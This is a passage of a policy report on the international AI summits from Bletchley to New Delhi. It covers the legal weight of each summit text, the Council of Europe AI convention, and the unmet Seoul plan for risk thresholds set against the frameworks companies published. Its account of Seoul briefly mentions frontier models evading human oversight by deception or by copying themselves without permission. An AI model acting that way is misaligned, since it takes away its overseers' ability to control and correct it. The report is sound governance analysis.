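# The AI summits after Bletchley: why agreement on frontier risk faded and no binding rules followed

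## The summits from Bletchley to New Delhi

The AI summits are international meetings where heads of government, ministers, technology companies and researchers discuss how to govern artificial intelligence. The British government hosted the first at Bletchley Park in November 2023. South Korea, France and India hosted the next three, and Switzerland will host the fifth in Geneva in June 2027. At each summit so far, governments have endorsed a declaration or statement that was not legally binding. The first set out a plan for dealing with the dangers of the most capable AI systems. By the fourth, the focus was mostly on who gets to use AI and benefit from it.

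### How a summit comes about

The summit series has no treaty, charter or permanent staff. A government offers to host, invites the states, companies and experts it wants, sets the agenda, and drafts the text it asks the others to endorse. Velasco, Martinet and colleagues (2025), who had held a workshop with organisers of the earlier summits, called this an "improvised sequence" in *The Future of the AI Summit Series*. There is no set procedure for choosing a host, whereas the G7 rotates its chair in a fixed order and countries bid to host the UN climate conferences.

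Velasco and colleagues saw merit in the loose format. A leader who can fit the event to national priorities will put time and prestige into it, and negotiators can use that visibility to get commitments from the guests. But the same freedom makes each summit different from the last. Before the Paris meeting, they warned that the focus might drift and that later hosts might know less about the safety of advanced AI than the first ones. They recommended a small standing secretariat and joint planning by three successive hosts. Eighteen months later, in an update to *The Future of the AI Summit Series*, Velasco, Schuler and colleagues (2026) found the informal structures, host-driven agendas and ad hoc secretariat still in place. Another problem, which Hickok, Mohan and colleagues (2026) pointed out in *Multistakeholder Promises and Power Gaps in Global AI Summits*, is that nobody is responsible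 for checking at each summit what happened to the promises made at the previous one.

### Bletchley Park, November 2023

The idea of a British AI summit predates the alarm about frontier systems. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025) traces it to a House of Lords committee, which in 2018 proposed a global meeting in London on the ethical use of AI by the end of 2019. That deadline had passed by the time OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022 and worry grew that Britain's light-touch approach to AI might not be enough. The government responded with a summit and a state institute to test AI models. It declined to regulate the development of the most advanced systems at home, so it was asking other governments to take the risks of these systems seriously without having a law of its own to show them.

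About 150 people from governments, companies, universities and civil society attended the two-day summit. Twenty-eight countries and the European Union sent representatives. In *UK AI Summit Debrief Part 1*, published by the Washington think tank CSIS, Michael Frank counted nine participating countries that belonged to none of the main groups then working on AI rules (the G7, the OECD and the Global Partnership on AI). These included China, Indonesia, Kenya, Nigeria and Saudi Arabia.

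China's presence was the main diplomatic event of the summit. Sunak (2023), in the *Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit*, argued that a serious strategy for AI safety has to begin with all the leading AI powers, and noted with some satisfaction that China had signed. Liz Truss, a former prime minister from Sunak's own party, had opposed the invitation, writing to him that nobody reasonable would expect China to keep to what such a summit agreed. An article in the South China Morning Post conceded that she may well be right but defended the invitation because only the United States outranks China in AI investment and development. A year later the Carnegie Endowment (2024) also judged the decision correct. Truss's objection would carry more weight against a treaty, since the Bletchley signatories made few commitments that any of them could break.

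The welcome had limits, though. On the second day Britain gathered a smaller group of "like-minded" governments and left China off the published list. China's science ministry then announced that its vice minister, Wu Zhaohui, had attended that day's ministerial meeting (The Japan Times, 2023), though Wu appeared in neither the official handshakes nor the group photograph. Frank noticed a similar omission in the talks, where delegates discussed cyberattacks mainly as a threat from criminals and other non-state actors, even though many people working on AI and cybersecurity in Washington were preoccupied with the threat from China. Agreement seems to have come partly from leaving out the dangers that states pose to each other.

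### What the governments agreed

*The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) used "frontier" AI for highly capable general-purpose models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in today's most advanced models", and for some specialised systems with harmful capabilities. In 2023 the term referred chiefly to the models behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Bard, according to a discussion paper the UK government published the week before the declaration.

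This definition covers whatever models are strongest at the time, rather than setting a fixed level of ability. The systems the signatories had in mind in 2023 have since fallen behind the frontier, and the declaration's words now apply to much more powerful ones. Some critics thought the term was evasive. *AI Safety Summit Faces Criticisms for Narrow Focus*, in Infosecurity Magazine, traced it to an OpenAI white paper of July 2023 and quoted Andrew Strait of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, who called it an "undefinable moving-target term" that let existing models escape regulation. Strait was writing in July, when the industry's own definition covered only models that *exceed* the best existing ones. The governments wrote "match or exceed", which includes the best existing models. That answers part of his complaint, though the threshold still rises as models improve.

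Frontier risk is the risk of severe harm from such systems, and the signatories named two causes. One is "potential intentional misuse", such as using a model to prepare a biological or cyber attack. The other is "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". The UK government's briefing *AI Safety Summit* (2023) had called this "loss of control", meaning that an advanced system stops acting in line with what people value and intend. The signatories were especially concerned about cybersecurity and biotechnology, and about frontier systems amplifying disinformation. Their strongest warning was of the "potential for serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional".

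The word "potential" allowed a government to sign that sentence while thinking catastrophe very unlikely. Frank reported that the delegates regarded the systems of the day as "relatively easily controlled" and saw no existential risk in them. But they shared a worry about where the technology was heading, and they admitted that nobody fully understood its capabilities or could predict them well.

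The Bletchley signatories set an agenda in two parts. Governments would first identify the risks that concerned them all and build a common scientific understanding of them. They would then build "respective risk-based policies", meaning that each country would write its own rules, and the signatories added that approaches might differ with national circumstances and legal frameworks. They also asked countries to consider a "pro-innovation and proportionate" approach to regulation, so some of the vocabulary of the later summits was already in use at Bletchley.

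Much of the practical work took place outside the declaration. The countries present backed a scientific report on frontier AI led by Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and Turing Award winner. It became the International AI Safety Report. Britain launched its AI Safety Institute, a state body that tests advanced models, and the United States announced its own. Seven companies, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, had published safety policies shortly before the meeting. On the second day, governments and leading developers agreed on a plan for testing new models before release. The declaration had 28 signatory countries, but only ten signed the testing plan, according to the law firm Bird & Bird's *Global superpowers sign agreement on AI safety at Bletchley Park*.

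The UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023) records that several participants suggested voluntary commitments would eventually need a legal or regulatory footing. It also records a suggestion that governments might, in some circumstances, presume a model dangerous until its developer had proved it safe. The participants left both ideas for the summits in Korea and France.

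### The complaint about who and what was missing

Two days before the summit opened, more than 100 organisations and individuals sent Sunak an open letter calling it a "missed opportunity". The signatories included Amnesty International, Mozilla and the main British and American trade union federations. *AI Summit is dominated by Big Tech and a "missed opportunity"* (Cantwell-Corn, 2023) sets out their case. They wrote that the summit was a "closed door event" focused on remote dangers from systems built by the same companies that now wanted to shape the rules, while people were already losing jobs to an algorithm's decision, or loans because of their postcode. Kamala Harris, then US vice president, made a milder version of the argument in London on the summit's first day, asking whether it is not existential for an elderly man when a faulty algorithm throws him off his healthcare plan.

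Others objected to the guest list. Britain had invited China and left out 21 of the EU's 27 members. Three African and two Latin American countries attended. Wu Zhaohui's delegation asked at the opening session for more representation of developing countries in AI governance, as Xinhua reported in *China calls for AI safety cooperation at summit* (2023).

The organisers had expected much of this. In their briefing in the weeks before the summit, they wrote that the focus on misuse and loss of control was "not to minimise the wider societal risks" such as bias, misinformation and mass automation. They argued that those risks were already being addressed at the OECD, the Council of Europe and other forums, as well as in domestic policy, and that a useful discussion of frontier systems required a small group. To compensate for the group's size, they held 24 preparatory events, described in another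 of the UK government's papers titled *AI Safety Summit* (2023). In the chair's summary, they recorded the participants' view that work on frontier risks and work on present harms are "not mutually exclusive".

This division of labour is reasonable, and the declaration does list fairness, privacy and bias among the matters that the signatories called critically important. It is less convincing as an answer to the people who wrote the letter. The organisers pointed to domestic processes that included a white paper on AI regulation, but Lilian Edwards, a professor of technology law at Newcastle University, replied that the white paper "makes no regulatory changes". The preparatory events were aimed at a wide range of *domestic* voices, so they could do little for countries without an invitation. On that point, ministers replied in the UK Parliament's *Update on the AI Safety Summit* (2023)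 that the signatories accounted for a majority of the world's population and economy. This is true, since they included China, India, Indonesia, Brazil, Nigeria and the United States, but most of the world's governments had no part in the text.

### The summits that followed

Britain co-hosted the second meeting with South Korea in Seoul. The event's name no longer included the word "safety", but the UK government's *About the AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) still promised discussions centred on safety. Leaders agreed a declaration on the first day and ministers agreed a separate statement on the second; both are in the Australian government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024). France called the Paris meeting the AI Action Summit, and its statement was on "inclusive and sustainable" AI (Council of the EU, *Endorsement of the Statement on Inclusive and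 Sustainable Artificial intelligence*, 2025). India was the first host from the Global South. IAPS's *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit* (2026) reports that delegates from more than 100 countries attended.

| Date | Host | Official name | Main document |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 November 2023 | United Kingdom (Bletchley Park) | AI Safety Summit | Bletchley Declaration |
| 21–22 May 2024 | South Korea, with the United Kingdom (Seoul) | AI Seoul Summit | Seoul Declaration; Seoul Ministerial Statement |
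| 10–11 February 2025 | France (Paris) | AI Action Summit | Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet |
| 16–21 February 2026 | India (New Delhi) | AI Impact Summit | New Delhi Declaration |
| 21–22 June 2027 | Switzerland (Geneva) | Geneva AI Summit 2027 | – |
| 2028 | United Arab Emirates | – | – |

The last two rows show how hosting typically works. Swissinfo's *Switzerland to host 2027 world summit on artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that Guy Parmelin, the Swiss president, announced Geneva as the 2027 host during the New Delhi summit and named the Emirates as host for 2028. In April, Hickok and colleagues still considered the Emirati plan unconfirmed. In August, BAKOM, the Swiss communications office, gave Geneva's dates and theme, "Bridging Innovation and Trust", in *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026).

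Hosts control the agenda and the draft, which must partly explain why each summit "reflected the character" of its host, as Digital Watch put it in *Geneva 2027 Summit and Switzerland's vision for AI*. But guest governments decide for themselves whether to endorse the text. The United States and China both signed at Bletchley, and both were among the 88 countries and international organisations that Fortune (2026) counted behind the New Delhi Declaration. What changed between the first text and the fourth, and why did governments that had put catastrophic harm at the centre of the first accept such a different subject in the fourth?

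## What makes a commitment binding, and what the summit texts commit states to

None of the four summit texts was binding, so governments' legal duties did not change when the subject moved from catastrophic harm to access and growth. But the summits lost a shared description of the problem and the start of a route from that description to rules. How much that loss matters depends on what a non-binding text can achieve and how much the four texts differ.

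### When a promise binds a state

A binding commitment is an obligation that a state accepts under international law, normally by treaty, and is legally responsible for breaking. The United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969) sets the rules for entering into such commitments. It defines a treaty as a written agreement between states under international law, "whatever its particular designation". States may therefore call their text a declaration, a charter or a protocol, and it binds them if they meant it to.

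Signing a treaty is often not enough to bind a state. Under the Vienna Convention, a signature binds a state if the text provides for that or the negotiating states intended it. Otherwise the state consents by a later step, usually ratification. The treaty must then enter into force, on a date or condition that the negotiators wrote into it. From that day every party must perform it in good faith and cannot use its own domestic law as an excuse for not doing so. A state that has signed but not yet ratified has a smaller duty to refrain from acts that would defeat the treaty's object and purpose, until it makes clear that it does not intend to join.

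The Reuters report *28 countries and the EU sign the "Bletchley Declaration" on AI* (James and Suleiman, 2023) used the word "sign", but signing carried none of these consequences. The declaration has no clause on ratification or entry into force. It also doesn't state that it is non-binding, which matters slightly because lawyers presume that a significant agreement between states is binding unless the parties indicate otherwise. *The Concept of Legalization* (Abbott, Keohane and colleagues, 2000) explains that when the parties have not spelled this out, one looks at the form of the text, the history of the negotiation and the nature of the promises. It cites the US State Department's view that very general undertakings, with no criteria for performance, frequently reflect an intention not to be bound. On this test the Bletchley Declaration is clearly non-binding, because its signatories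 affirmed, recognised, welcomed, encouraged and resolved.

The difference between a treaty and a declaration has practical effects even though no world police force exists. If a state breaks a treaty, an injured state can demand reparation and can sometimes retaliate lawfully, for example by withdrawing an equivalent trade concession. The two governments also have to argue about what the text means, because they can no longer respectably appeal to interest or power alone. If a state ignores a declaration, the others can only complain and apply political pressure. Abbott and colleagues were unsure how much this difference changes what states do when no court or agency enforces the treaty. But they noted that governments choose their words carefully, which suggests that governments think the difference matters.

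### Three scales for comparing commitments

A yes-or-no test puts all the summit texts in the same category. Abbott and colleagues, five scholars of international law and politics, proposed three scales that allow a finer comparison.

*Obligation* is the degree to which a rule legally binds the states that accept it. Unconditional duties, written in language that shows an intention to be bound, rank highest. Duties with escape clauses rank lower, followed by duties only to try, and then recommendations. Texts whose drafters expressly deny any intention to create law rank lowest.

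*Precision* is how clearly a rule specifies the conduct it requires. It ranges from rules that leave only narrow questions of interpretation to rules so vague that nobody could determine whether a state had complied.

*Delegation* is how much authority states give a third party to interpret the rule, apply it, settle disputes about it or add to it. It ranges from a mere forum for negotiation at the low end to a court with binding jurisdiction at the high end.

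How binding a text is, how precise it is and how much authority it delegates can vary independently. The 1963 treaty that banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere is binding and quite precise but delegates almost no authority. The Helsinki Final Act of 1975, a Cold War accord on European security, is moderately precise and expressly not binding. The World Trade Organization's agreement on intellectual property ranks high on all three. A binding duty can also be weak, such as the treaty duty of International Monetary Fund members to "endeavor" to adopt certain economic policies, with due regard to their circumstances.

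None of the scales measures how demanding a rule is. Abbott and colleagues give the example of drivers who normally travel at 50 miles per hour and take "slowly" to mean ten miles per hour less. A "drive slowly" sign would bring them down to 40, while a precise limit of 55 would not slow them at all. A text could therefore score well on legal form while changing very little.

### One sentence from each summit

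The table applies the scales to one operative sentence from each summit. For Seoul, the sentence comes from the ministers' statement, because governments set themselves a task there.

| Text | Operative words | Obligation | Precision | Delegation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, 2023 | "identify, understand and as appropriate act" | Low: a political resolve | Low: each government judges what is appropriate | Low: further meetings |
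| Seoul Ministerial Statement, 2024 | "plan to collaborate" on identifying risk thresholds | Low: a stated plan | Medium: a product and a date | Low: none |
| Paris statement, 2025 | "note the voluntary commitments" | Lowest: no promise | Nothing to comply with | None |
| New Delhi Declaration, 2026 | "take note of" a "voluntary and non-binding framework" | Lowest: duty expressly denied | Nothing to comply with | None |

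The Bletchley declaration, published by the UK government, uses the strongest verb in any of the four rows, "act", but the words "as appropriate" remove most of its force. A government that did nothing could say that no action had been appropriate, and no outsider could prove it wrong. The signatories said they would work through existing international forums and later safety summits, which is the lowest level on the delegation scale.

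The Seoul ministers were more exact, and theirs is the only one of the four sentences in the table that a government could visibly fail to honour. In the text that the Australian government reproduces, they planned to work with companies, civil society and academics to identify the level at which the risk from a frontier model would be severe without safeguards, "with the ambition of developing proposals" before the next summit, in France in February 2025. "Ambition" is a hedge, but anyone could check at that summit whether the proposals existed.

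In the sentence from the AI Action Summit (2025) in Paris, governments praised the two earlier summits and noted the voluntary commitments made there, but promised nothing themselves. Elsewhere in the statement, participants reaffirmed a commitment, first made at the UN, to set up a global dialogue on AI governance and an independent scientific panel, both of which now exist. Governments do sometimes keep promises that nobody can enforce, and it helps if the promise is to create something specific, so that it is clear whether they have done it.

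In New Delhi the governments took note of seven initiatives, including a charter on spreading access to AI, a network of scientific institutions and a playbook on infrastructure. The declaration of the AI Impact Summit (2026) contains the word "voluntary" ten times and "non-binding" three times. Neither word appears in the Bletchley or Seoul texts, and "voluntary" appears once in the Paris statement. The words describe the attached frameworks and guidelines rather than the declaration itself, so its legal status is the same as Bletchley's. But the New Delhi drafters repeatedly spelled out the absence of a duty, which the Bletchley drafters had left unstated.

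Abbott and colleagues sorted international arrangements into eight classes and put the G7 in the lowest, with low scores on all three scales. The summit texts also belong in that class. The Seoul sentence comes closest to qualifying for a higher one, but only on precision.

The risks the governments described show the loss more clearly than the legal scores do. At Bletchley they warned of catastrophic harm. In Seoul the ministers said that a model could pose severe risks by helping someone acquire chemical or biological weapons, or by evading human oversight through deception or copying itself without permission. The only risks the Paris participants undertook to address were those to "information integrity". The word "risk" does not appear in the New Delhi Declaration. Progress towards rules also stopped after Seoul, since neither of the later texts contains a next step on frontier systems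 comparable to the Seoul plan.

### How many governments endorsed each text

The day after governments agreed the Bletchley Declaration, the UK government wrote that it recognised a "shared consensus on the opportunities and risks of AI". "Consensus" can mean that many governments endorsed a text, or that the governments that endorsed it agreed on something substantial. The number of endorsements has risen sharply since 2023.

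| Text | Countries | Organisations | United States | United Kingdom | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration | 28 | EU | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Seoul Declaration (leaders) | 10 | EU | Yes | Yes | No |
| Seoul Ministerial Statement | 27 | EU | Yes | Yes | No |
| Paris statement | 58 | EU, African Union Commission | No | No | Yes |
| New Delhi Declaration | 87 | EU, one UN fund | Yes | Yes | Yes |

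The United States and China have endorsed the same summit text only twice, at Bletchley and at New Delhi. Russia and Ukraine also endorsed the New Delhi text, as did Iran and Israel. An agreement that all four governments can accept during their conflicts is unlikely to constrain any of them very much.

Published counts for the same summit differ partly because some people count the EU as a country. The UK government's original list for Bletchley has 28 countries and the EU. New Zealand joined on 23 October 2024, so 29 countries and the EU is now also correct. For Seoul, the number depends on the document. The leaders' declaration came from a small invited group of ten countries and the EU, the same group that had met company heads on the second day at Bletchley, according to the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023). Compared with the original Bletchley list, the wider group of ministers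 at Seoul had lost Brazil, China and Ireland and gained Mexico and New Zealand.

Participants from more than 100 countries attended the AI Action Summit in Paris, but the list of endorsers issued with its statement has 60 names, two of them organisations. For New Delhi, the list that the Indian foreign service published has 89 names: 87 countries, the EU and the International Fund for Agricultural Development, a UN agency. Fortune counted 88 countries and organisations, most likely because of a late addition like New Zealand's.

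Participation also widened less between Bletchley and Paris than the rise from 28 countries to 58 suggests. Thirty-six of the Paris countries had not been on the original Bletchley list, but 21 were EU members, whose interests the EU had already represented. The other 15 included South Africa, Mexico, Senegal and Thailand. Six Bletchley signatories were missing from the Paris list: the United States, Britain, Israel, the Philippines, Saudi Arabia and Türkiye. By New Delhi, all of them except Türkiye had endorsed a summit text again.

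### Does wide agreement have to be shallow?

According to a well-known argument in political science, a long list of signatures on an agreement means little until one knows what the signatories had to do. Other scholars had found that states usually comply with their treaties, even with hardly any enforcement, and concluded that enforcement matters little. In *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) replied that states choose their treaties and tend to choose ones they can keep. They compared their colleagues' reasoning to that of a school board member who cuts an orchestra's rehearsals, hears very few wrong notes at its concerts and decides that rehearsals were a waste of money, without noticing that the orchestra has switched to easier pieces.

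The depth of cooperation in an agreement is how far it requires states to depart from what they would have done without it. A simple model shows why depth is hard to sustain. Two states each charge a tariff of 100 percent and consider a treaty to lower both. The deeper the cut, the more each state gains if the other complies, but the temptation to cheat grows faster. To sustain the treaty, each state must be ready to punish cheating by raising its own tariff for a time. In the model, a 5 percent cut needs a punishment lasting two periods, and even a threat to retaliate forever cannot support a cut of more than about 37 percent.

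The summits have no punishment for breaking a promise. If the tariff model is a fair guide, governments could therefore rely on each other only for promises they had little reason to break. A promise to "take note of" something is of that kind. The model fits a promise to delay a powerful AI system fairly well, because a government that delays while its rival presses ahead is in much the same position as a state that cuts its tariff and is cheated. It is a weaker guide to promises to share safety research, since a government may lose nothing by sharing.

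Downs and colleagues then argued that deep cooperation may require keeping out states that would often break the rules, which could explain why many deep regimes have few members and large ones tend to be shallow. They stopped short of calling this a law and wrote that they "do not know" whether the trade-off is real.

Later evidence is divided. *A Deepening/Widening Tradeoff?*, a statistical study of the world trade system, found that both the GATT and its successor, the World Trade Organization, increased trade between members most when membership was smallest, and that the effect faded to insignificance as more countries joined. Gilligan's *Is There a Broader-Deeper Trade-off in International Multilateral Agreements?* (2004) showed mathematically that the trade-off depends on the assumption that all members must adopt identical policies. If members may adopt different policies, admitting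 a reluctant newcomer need not weaken what the others commit to. Gilligan's examples include the Montreal Protocol, the treaty on chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. It took effect in 1989 with 29 states and the European Community, which together accounted for 82 percent of world consumption of the main chemicals involved.

The Bletchley group was almost exactly that size, and it too included the leading powers in its field. Its members also meant to write their own national policies, so they weren't trying to impose one rule on all. By Gilligan's reasoning, their number did not make a shallow agreement inevitable.

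The summits do not fit the trade-off neatly either. If small groups went deeper, the ten leaders in Seoul should have promised more than the 27 ministers. The leaders' declaration supported the creation of safety institutes, and its annex expressed a "shared ambition" to build a network for safety science, but it was the ministers who produced a plan with a subject and a deadline. Across the whole series the pattern does look like a trade-off, since the New Delhi text had the most endorsements and the least substance. It was probably easy to endorse because it required nothing. But that explains the number of endorsements better than it explains why the hosts and their guests wanted such a text. It also does not explain Paris well, where the text required little and the United States and Britain still refused to sign.

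### Can a shallow text grow deeper?

The best reply to Downs and colleagues accepts most of what they wrote but adds that states may begin with a weak commitment, because they can agree on nothing stronger, and build on it later. *Hard and Soft Law in International Governance* (Abbott and Snidal 2000) argues that states often prefer softer arrangements and that these can suit some problems better than hard law does. Abbott and colleagues observed that such arrangements are common where states dispute the norms and guard their sovereignty closely; both conditions apply to AI.

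Two precedents are often cited for general or aspirational texts leading to binding rules. In 1985 governments adopted a convention to protect the ozone layer that mostly urged action in general terms, and two years later they added precise limits in the Montreal Protocol. The Universal Declaration of Human Rights of 1948 was aspirational, and the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights of 1966 turned many of its ideas into binding duties. The ozone case is less encouraging for the summits than people tend to assume, because the 1985 convention was already a binding treaty and its parties only had to make their duties specific. The human rights case is a closer match because the Declaration created no legal duty, but it took 18 years to get from there to the Covenant.

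International rules do not automatically gain legal strength over time. Abbott and colleagues mention the whaling regime, whose legal strength stayed roughly constant, and the rules on exchange rates, which grew weaker when governments abandoned fixed rates. At the AI summits, the Seoul ministers were more specific than the Bletchley signatories had been, but later texts became vaguer. The New Delhi meeting came more than two years after Bletchley, about as long as the ozone negotiators took to get from a vague convention to a precise protocol.

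Even Downs and colleagues accepted that cooperation on arms, trade and the environment may start with agreements that need little enforcement. They doubted that it could continue that way once keeping the promises became burdensome. The AI summits did not get far enough to test whether they were right.

### The treaty outside the summits

A binding international text on AI exists, but the summits did not produce it. On 17 May 2024, four days before the leaders met in Seoul, the Council of Europe adopted its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights, Democracy and the Rule of Law. The Council is a human rights organisation of 46 states, separate from the EU. The EU and 11 non-member states, including the United States, took part in the two years of negotiations, according to TRT World's *Council of Europe adopts first global treaty on Artificial Intelligence*.

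Parties to the convention must ensure that AI systems are consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law from design to retirement. They must keep AI systems from undermining democratic institutions and have rules on transparency and oversight, including ways to identify AI-generated content. They must also provide procedural safeguards for people whose rights an AI system affects. These duties differ from those the Bletchley agenda pointed to, because the convention's declared aim is to protect rights and democratic government rather than to prevent catastrophic misuse or loss of control.

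The convention's wording is soft for a treaty. Parties shall "seek to ensure that, as appropriate for the context", people know when they are dealing with a machine. Doughty Street Chambers' *The Artificial Intelligence Framework Convention*, an analysis by British barristers, describes the language as largely that of encouragement. "As appropriate" lets parties qualify their commitment just as the Bletchley signatories did, although this text is legally binding. Once in force, the convention would score high on obligation and low on precision on Abbott and colleagues' scales, much like the ozone convention of 1985.

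The treaty has broad exemptions, and Hoxtell (2025), in *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation*, expects those for national security and for most private-sector activity to limit its effect. The convention covers public authorities and companies acting for them. For other companies, each party can either apply the convention's provisions directly or take "other appropriate measures", as The Loop's *What the Council of Europe's new treaty tells us* explains. Private firms build nearly all frontier AI, so the convention's effect on it depends heavily on that choice. Norway has declared that it will apply the convention's principles and obligations to private actors, while Ukraine chose other measures. The EU declared that it would meet the duty through its own AI Act. Ratifying therefore requires little of European companies that EU law did not already require, so in the terms of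 Downs and colleagues the cooperation is shallow, even though the treaty is legally binding.

The Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* lists 20 states and the EU as signatories. Fifteen of the states belong to the Council of Europe, and the other five are Canada, Israel, Japan, the United States and Uruguay. China and India have not signed, and none of the EU's 27 members has signed in its own name. Only the EU has ratified the convention, which it did on 15 May 2026 at a ministerial meeting in Chișinău (Council of Europe, 2026).

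The Council of Europe said when Canada and Japan signed that the convention needs five ratifications, at least three of them from Council of Europe members, and then takes effect on the first day of the month after a further three months have passed. In late October 2026, the Dutch register still listed only the EU as having ratified. Because of the three-month wait, even immediate further ratifications could not have brought the convention into force by December 2026, and it is not in force now.

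Mujib Jimoh, an international lawyer cited in Portfolio's *Aláírni könnyű, betartani már nehezebb* (2026), calls the result "expressive hard law". Governments gain a reputation for supporting the first binding AI treaty before they have to change anything at home. Signing still commits them to more than endorsing a summit text does, because even before ratifying they have a duty not to defeat the treaty's purpose. Portfolio suggests two reasons for the delay in ratification. The first is that parliaments and ministries have to approve the text and check it against domestic law. The second is that entry into force would start the work of a conference of the parties, which would interpret the convention, monitor how governments carry it out and gradually settle what they can expect of one another. The conference would not be a court and could not punish governments. The convention needs four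 more ratifications to enter into force, at least three of them from Council of Europe members.

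## The promise to agree risk thresholds and what became of it

The Seoul ministers gave themselves less than nine months to develop proposals on risk thresholds, but the Paris summit ended without any. Companies set their own thresholds, and lawmakers in Europe and two American states then made this a legal requirement. Governments narrowed their joint work to methods for testing models.

### How a threshold works

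*Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025) defines a threshold as a "predefined point above which additional mitigations are deemed necessary". Specialists distinguish several kinds. In the narrow sense, a risk threshold is a probability of harm combined with its severity. In American aviation, for example, the chance of a failure that prevents safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight hour. A capability threshold is something a model can do that makes particular safeguards necessary. A red line is a capability that is unacceptable whatever the safeguards, and a compute threshold is an amount of computation used in training. In AI diplomacy, "risk threshold" also covers levels of capability.

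To set a risk threshold for help with biological weapons, a government or developer first names the capability, such as giving a terrorist group practical help that it could not get elsewhere. It then chooses a test, such as an uplift study, in which volunteers with no training in biology attempt harmless laboratory tasks, some with the model and some with only the internet. Next it sets the level, for example that the volunteers with the model complete twice as many tasks as the others. Finally, it decides what the developer must do if the model reaches that level. Below the level, the developer may release the model normally. Above it, the developer must first add filters against dangerous questions and protect the model from theft, and it may not release the model if these safeguards fail their tests. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls such rules "if-then commitments".

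The level is the hardest part of a threshold to justify. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a government will accept an added risk of one in 10,000 per year that a model enables a mass-casualty attack. If ten groups a year attempt one, and each has a one-in-a-million chance of success without the model, the model can raise each group's chance to 11 in a million. If a hundred groups try, it can raise each group's chance only to two in a million. A model that just meets the limit with ten groups would therefore exceed it about tenfold with a hundred, and nobody knows how many groups there are. There is also no agreed way to convert volunteers' scores on harmless tasks into a terrorist's chance of success.

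### What the ministers planned in Seoul

Paragraph 1.3 of the *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024) covers the risk from chemical and biological weapons only where a model helps "non-state actors". The ministers left out help to a government's weapons programme, much as the delegates at Bletchley had mostly avoided the cyber threat from states.

Paragraph 1.4 concerns a model's "capability or propensity to evade human oversight", for example by getting around its safeguards. The word "propensity" makes the task harder, because testers would have to find out what a model tends to do as well as what it can do.

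In paragraph W3, the ministers planned to have proposals on thresholds ready "for consideration" before the Paris summit. They also meant to define the capabilities that could pose severe risks, two of which they had named in outline, and to set levels for them. They left the tests largely to their safety institutes, which were to work on common guidelines. They did not say what a government or company would have to do when a model reached a threshold.

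The British government described the plan more boldly than the ministers had, announcing in *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* that countries had agreed for the first time to develop "shared risk thresholds". The ministers had not called the thresholds shared, and had only hoped to have proposals to consider. Michelle Donelan, then Britain's technology secretary, said companies would set thresholds beyond which they would not release a model. Countries would work together on where risks become severe, but their thresholds came with no consequence.

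### From Seoul to Paris

Some work on thresholds followed in 2024. The OECD held a public consultation from late July to 1 October, with 45 participants. It also surveyed experts in September and October with Oxford University and the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research institute; 166 of the 379 people invited took part. In November, Britain's safety institute and GovAI held a conference for AI developers in San Francisco. The UK government's *UK to bring global AI developers together ahead of AI Action Summit* had described it as a chance to discuss the developers' safety plans, including ways of setting thresholds.

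By January 2025 even supporters of the summits were paying little attention to the ministers' promise. *What Success Looks Like for the French AI Action Summit*, by Dennis, Clifford and colleagues, asked for progress reports on the companies' frameworks, the International AI Safety Report and the network of safety institutes, but not on the governments' thresholds. By contrast, *AI risk thresholds*, by the think tank CFG, urged the Seoul signatories to use the Paris summit to start building compatible systems of risk management, "beginning with risk thresholds".

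A two-hour session on thresholds took place on 7 February, three days before the summit opened, at an engineering school in Palaiseau, outside Paris. The programme, *Thresholds for Frontier AI*, mentioned the Seoul ambition and listed speakers from Google DeepMind, Meta, the EU's AI Office and the OECD's nuclear agency. Afterwards the organisers published *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, which ended with open questions, including what should happen when a model crosses a threshold. The ministers had hoped to have proposals by then. The full survey results appeared in August 2025, six months after the summit.

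Governments adopted no thresholds in Paris. The companies' promises also received little attention there, because the programme "excluded follow-up" from the firms that had made them in Seoul, according to *We Need to Avert an AI Safety Winter*, from the British defence think tank RUSI.

### What the companies promised and who delivered

On 21 May 2024, the day before the ministers issued their statement, 16 companies agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. The commitments, reproduced in the online AI policy archive AGORA as *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), were voluntary but much more specific than the ministers' plan. Each company would set thresholds at which severe risks would be "deemed intolerable" unless adequately mitigated. It would explain how it had chosen them, with input from its home government "as appropriate", and what it would do if a model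 reached one. If no safeguards could keep the risk below the threshold, it would not develop or deploy the model. Each company was to publish a safety framework covering these points by the Paris summit.

Four more companies joined later, bringing the total to 20. The table follows a list kept in *Frontier AI Safety Policies* by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models.

| | First 16 signatories | Later signatories |
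|---|---|---|
| Published a framework | Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, OpenAI, xAI | Magic, Nvidia |
| Published a different kind of document | IBM, Samsung | – |
| Published no framework | Inflection AI, Mistral AI, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu AI | 01.AI, MiniMax |

An earlier version of METR's list already had the same ten of the first 16 companies, though xAI's framework was still a draft, dated 10 February 2025, the day the Paris summit opened. None of the three Chinese signatories (Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI) had published a framework by the time of *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025). The total seems to have stalled, since *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) still counted twelve developers with a published framework.

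Ten of the 16 companies kept part of the promise, which is a better record than the governments' own, and the ten include most of the leading Western developers. Whether those ten kept the rest of it depends on what they wrote.

### What the frameworks commit companies to

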